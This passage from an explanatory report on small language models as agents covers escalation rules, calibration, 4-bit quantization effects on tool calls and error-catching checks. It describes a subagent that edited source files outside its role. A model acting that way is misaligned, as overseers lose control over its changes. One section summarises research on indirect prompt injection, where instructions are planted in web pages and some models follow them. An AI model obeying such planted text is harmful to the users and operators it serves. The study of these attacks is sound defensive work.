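A second search by a different method takes less work. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. If the first search finds *a* relevant records, the second finds *b*, and *m* records appear in both, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Suppose the first search finds 950 records, the second finds 900, and 855 appear in both. The estimate is 950 × 900 / 855 = 1,000, which matches the true total.

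This works only if the two searches miss different records. Suppose the second search finds 900 records but misses 40 of the 50 that the first one missed. The searches then have 890 records in common, and the estimated total is 961. Together they have found 960, so they appear to have missed one record when they actually missed 40. Two search agents that use the same model and index could easily have this problem. Pairing a keyword search with an embedding search would probably be a better test, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

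Testers can also add known records to the collection, or set aside some that experts have already found, and count how many the agent returns. This measures recall directly, but only for records like the ones in the test.

### Knowing when to ask for help

Small models would be safer if they reliably passed doubtful cases to a person or a larger model. The best rule for this depends on two costs. Suppose a human review costs $1 and a wrong action costs $4. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $4. That is less than $1 only if *p* is above 75%. In general, the model should act when

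*p* > 1 − (cost of review / cost of a wrong action)

To use this rule well, a model must estimate *p* accurately and apply the right threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on both. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. In most runs, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases.

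The models' thresholds differed widely and did not follow size. Qwen3.5-9B escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 56%, while the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family did so at 81%. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, had a threshold of 91%, and the larger GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53%. With the costs in the example, a model that acts on an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 60 cents on average compared with escalating it. A model that escalates an answer with an 85% chance of being right loses 40 cents on average compared with acting on it.

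The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Qwen3.5-9B did so in nearly all of its conditions, by up to 41 points. In the command-line tests described earlier, Suvarna and colleagues found that the same model's overconfidence grew from 38 to 41 points on a harder set of tasks, while that of the much larger GLM-5.2 grew from 13 to 15. Both models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the estimates were least accurate on the harder tasks, where escalation mattered most.

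Training can teach a model to apply the rule. When the prompt included the accuracy figure, Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on worked examples, made the right choice in essentially every case, including on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. Without that figure, the model made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The training therefore improved the model's arithmetic more than its knowledge of its own limits.

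*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether a developer could rely on the confidence that small models state. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence score with each answer. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but median confidence was always between 80% and 100%. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that all the models stated.

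If a model's confidence is uniformly too high, a developer can correct it by rescaling. But rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't help if wrong answers get scores as high as right ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, a useless confidence score ranks the right one higher 50% of the time. For these models, the figure ranged from 47% to 66%. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of school science questions correctly, but its confidence scores were barely better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

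Shen then looked for a confidence threshold above which a developer could be 95% sure that the error rate was below a set limit. With a limit of 20%, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, and with a limit of 10%, none did. This is partly because Shen used only 200 questions to set the thresholds. A model that gets 16 of 200 wrong has an observed error rate of 8%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

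*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports a more favourable result: across three datasets, small models' confidence scores ranked their answers about as reliably as larger models' scores did. This doesn't necessarily support delegation, since the small and large models could be equally mediocre. But it suggests that a larger model of the same kind won't automatically be better at spotting its own mistakes.

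A related weakness is deciding whether to call a tool at all, and training for tool calling can make it worse. *OculusMind ToolCall 8B v1* is a specialised version of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its maker reports that the extra training made single calls much better but left the model less likely to decline a call. Large general models can have the same fault. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*, a 4-bit build of a model that takes up 360 gigabytes at 16 bits, scored 84.6 on items that need a call and 56.7 on items that don't, according to its model card.

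### Instructions planted in retrieved text

A model that reads documents may come across instructions unrelated to its task. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The model receives its developer's instructions and the retrieved text in the same context, and it can mistake the text for instructions from the developer.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found such injections on 9,676 pages. They then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different examples.

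| Models | Followed the planted text | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed, size not public | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Small models did worst on both measures. When given pages as plain text, they followed the planted text 8% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Keeping the page's structure lowered the rates, though for some small models this was partly because the longer input didn't fit in the context and they failed altogether.

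At the measured frequency, a million random pages would include about eight with planted instructions, and a small model would follow the instructions on fewer than one of them. The true number of pages is higher, since the search covered only known wording in ordinary text. An agent that reads job applications or product listings is also at greater risk, because applicants and sellers may benefit from changing its output. Most of the planted instructions in this study were crude and not aimed at a particular company's agent.

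Deliberate attacks succeed more often, and a model's size is a poor guide to how safe it is against them. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the rate was 47.0% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 42.5% for one with 14 billion, and 27.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. An attack on a small model may sometimes fail only because the model is too weak to carry out the planted instruction.

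No model in these studies was immune to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Competitors could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. But real attackers can keep trying, and an agent that reads in bulk gives them many opportunities.

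### What 4-bit compression does to tool calls

Developers often store small models at 4 bits per parameter to fit them on cheap hardware, and test scores usually change little. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters scored 80.0%, against 81.3% for the 16-bit version. The 4-bit model also took up less memory, ran faster and was more accurate than a 16-bit model with 4 billion parameters.

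An unchanged score can hide a change in behaviour. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 9 to 35 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits on simulated customer service. Four models did both retail and telecom tasks and two did only one, which made ten comparisons. The final score did not change significantly in any comparison, but in two of the ten the model made significantly more faulty calls at 4 bits. The worst case was Gemma-4-31B on the telecom tasks.

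| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools outside its list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Conversations ended by too many errors | 5 of 456 | 46 of 456 |

Nearly all the faulty calls were to tools that existed but belonged to the simulated customer. The score stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered before reaching that limit. When Jang and colleagues counted a conversation as a success only if it had at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. A company whose software stops after two errors would have seen a large drop in successes that the standard score didn't show.

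Compression seldom produced new kinds of mistake. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit model's faulty calls named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. Models that rarely called the wrong tool at 16 bits mostly stayed safe at 4 bits, so a developer can check the uncompressed model's logs for this risk. Compression to 8 bits did little damage. In the case where compression did do damage, prompting the model to diagnose each failed call and try again removed the loss.

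Below 4 bits the danger is much greater. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on tool-calling tasks with requests mostly in Polish. All three models' scores collapsed between 3 bits and 2, with the 11-billion-parameter model falling from 71.6% to 4.5%. At 2 bits, most of that model's failures were answers invented at the first step, while the 7-billion-parameter model tended to run on for a long time before failing. A time limit might catch the long runs but not the invented answers.

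Other results depend heavily on the set-up. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), the 8-bit version of a Llama model recovered better from tool failures than the 4-bit version. For a Qwen model, which version recovered better depended on the wording of the prompt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that coding agents can keep their final accuracy at 4 bits but use tools differently and fail in different ways.

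### General models are uneven too

Large general models also make careless and inconsistent mistakes. Humanity's First Exam has 136 groups of four similar tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or sorting a list. Kelly and colleagues ran every task six times to estimate the chance that a model would get all four tasks in a group right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

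| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 | Right on all 16, symbol and number tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% |

The results only partly support the reply. The best models were inconsistent, but the cheap ones were far more so. The last column is the most relevant to tool calling, because 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. On symbol and number tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra was close to perfect, while GPT-6 Luna succeeded less than a third of the time.

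The smallest models also made 111 of the 132 errors in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one. In a tool call, this kind of error would put a wrong value in an argument even though the reasoning in the log was correct.

These figures overstate how often the models would fail at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. People working without tools got 91% of the original tasks right on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' score. The cheap models are hosted and their sizes are unknown, so their scores are a poor guide to how well small models that run locally would do.

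Developers who reduce a large model's reasoning to save money may lose some of its advantage. With less reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the stricter measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 67.6% to 35.3%.

### Which checks catch which errors

No single check covers all of these failures, and the cheapest checks cover the fewest.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
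| Schema validation | Unlisted tools, missing arguments, values of the wrong type | Valid calls to the wrong tool or device, calls that the model should have made |
| Evidence lookup | Invented quotations and sources | Omissions, quotations that don't answer the question, false statements in a genuine source |
| Random audits | Any error that a reviewer can recognise in the output | Rare errors, most omissions |
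| Read-only permissions | Unwanted changes to files, records and devices | Wrong or incomplete reports |
| Retesting after a change | New errors on the kinds of request in the test set | New errors on other kinds of request |

Schema validation would have stopped all of Gemma's faulty calls, because they were to tools not on its list. It can't catch a call to a real device that the user didn't mean, which was the usual mistake in the home-automation study. Prejzner's models show the same limit. Many of one model's failures at higher precision were malformed steps that software could repair, while another model mostly wrote well-formed steps with the wrong content.

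Evidence lookup is similarly narrow because it only checks that a quotation appears in the source. If someone has planted a false statement in a web page, an agent that quotes it will pass.

Random audits can find mistakes that nobody anticipated, but they need to be larger than many teams expect. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer has to check about 600 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake, and about 19,000 calls to measure the rate to within 0.1 percentage points. If mistakes cluster in one rare kind of request, sampling each kind equally will find them sooner than sampling from all traffic. The reviewer should be a person, or a program that compares the result with a trusted record, because a model may accept mistakes that it would have made.

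Read-only permissions are the only check in the table that doesn't depend on recognising a mistake. A search agent that can't edit files won't damage them, whether it is following a planted instruction, running on a compressed model or making an ordinary mistake. SWE-grep is restricted in this way. Delegent's subagents were not, and the smaller one sometimes edited the project's source files although the lead model was supposed to make all the changes. An agent that reads private data also needs limits on where it can send it, because read-only permissions don't prevent leaks.

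Developers need to retest because a result for one set-up may not hold for another. Shen found that confidence thresholds set on one kind of question did not carry over to another, and the Qwen model's recovery from tool failures depended on the prompt. A provider can also change the model without the developer doing anything. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could include the older model in their results.

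A quick retest won't detect a small rise in the error rate. If a new prompt doubles the rate from 0.5% to 1%, a test of 200 calls will contain about two mistakes instead of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, developers need to test about 4,700 calls with the old prompt and another 4,700 with the new one. Using the same calls for both prompts can reduce that number. Developers can also add each mistake that an audit finds to the test set, which otherwise contains only requests that someone thought of in advance.
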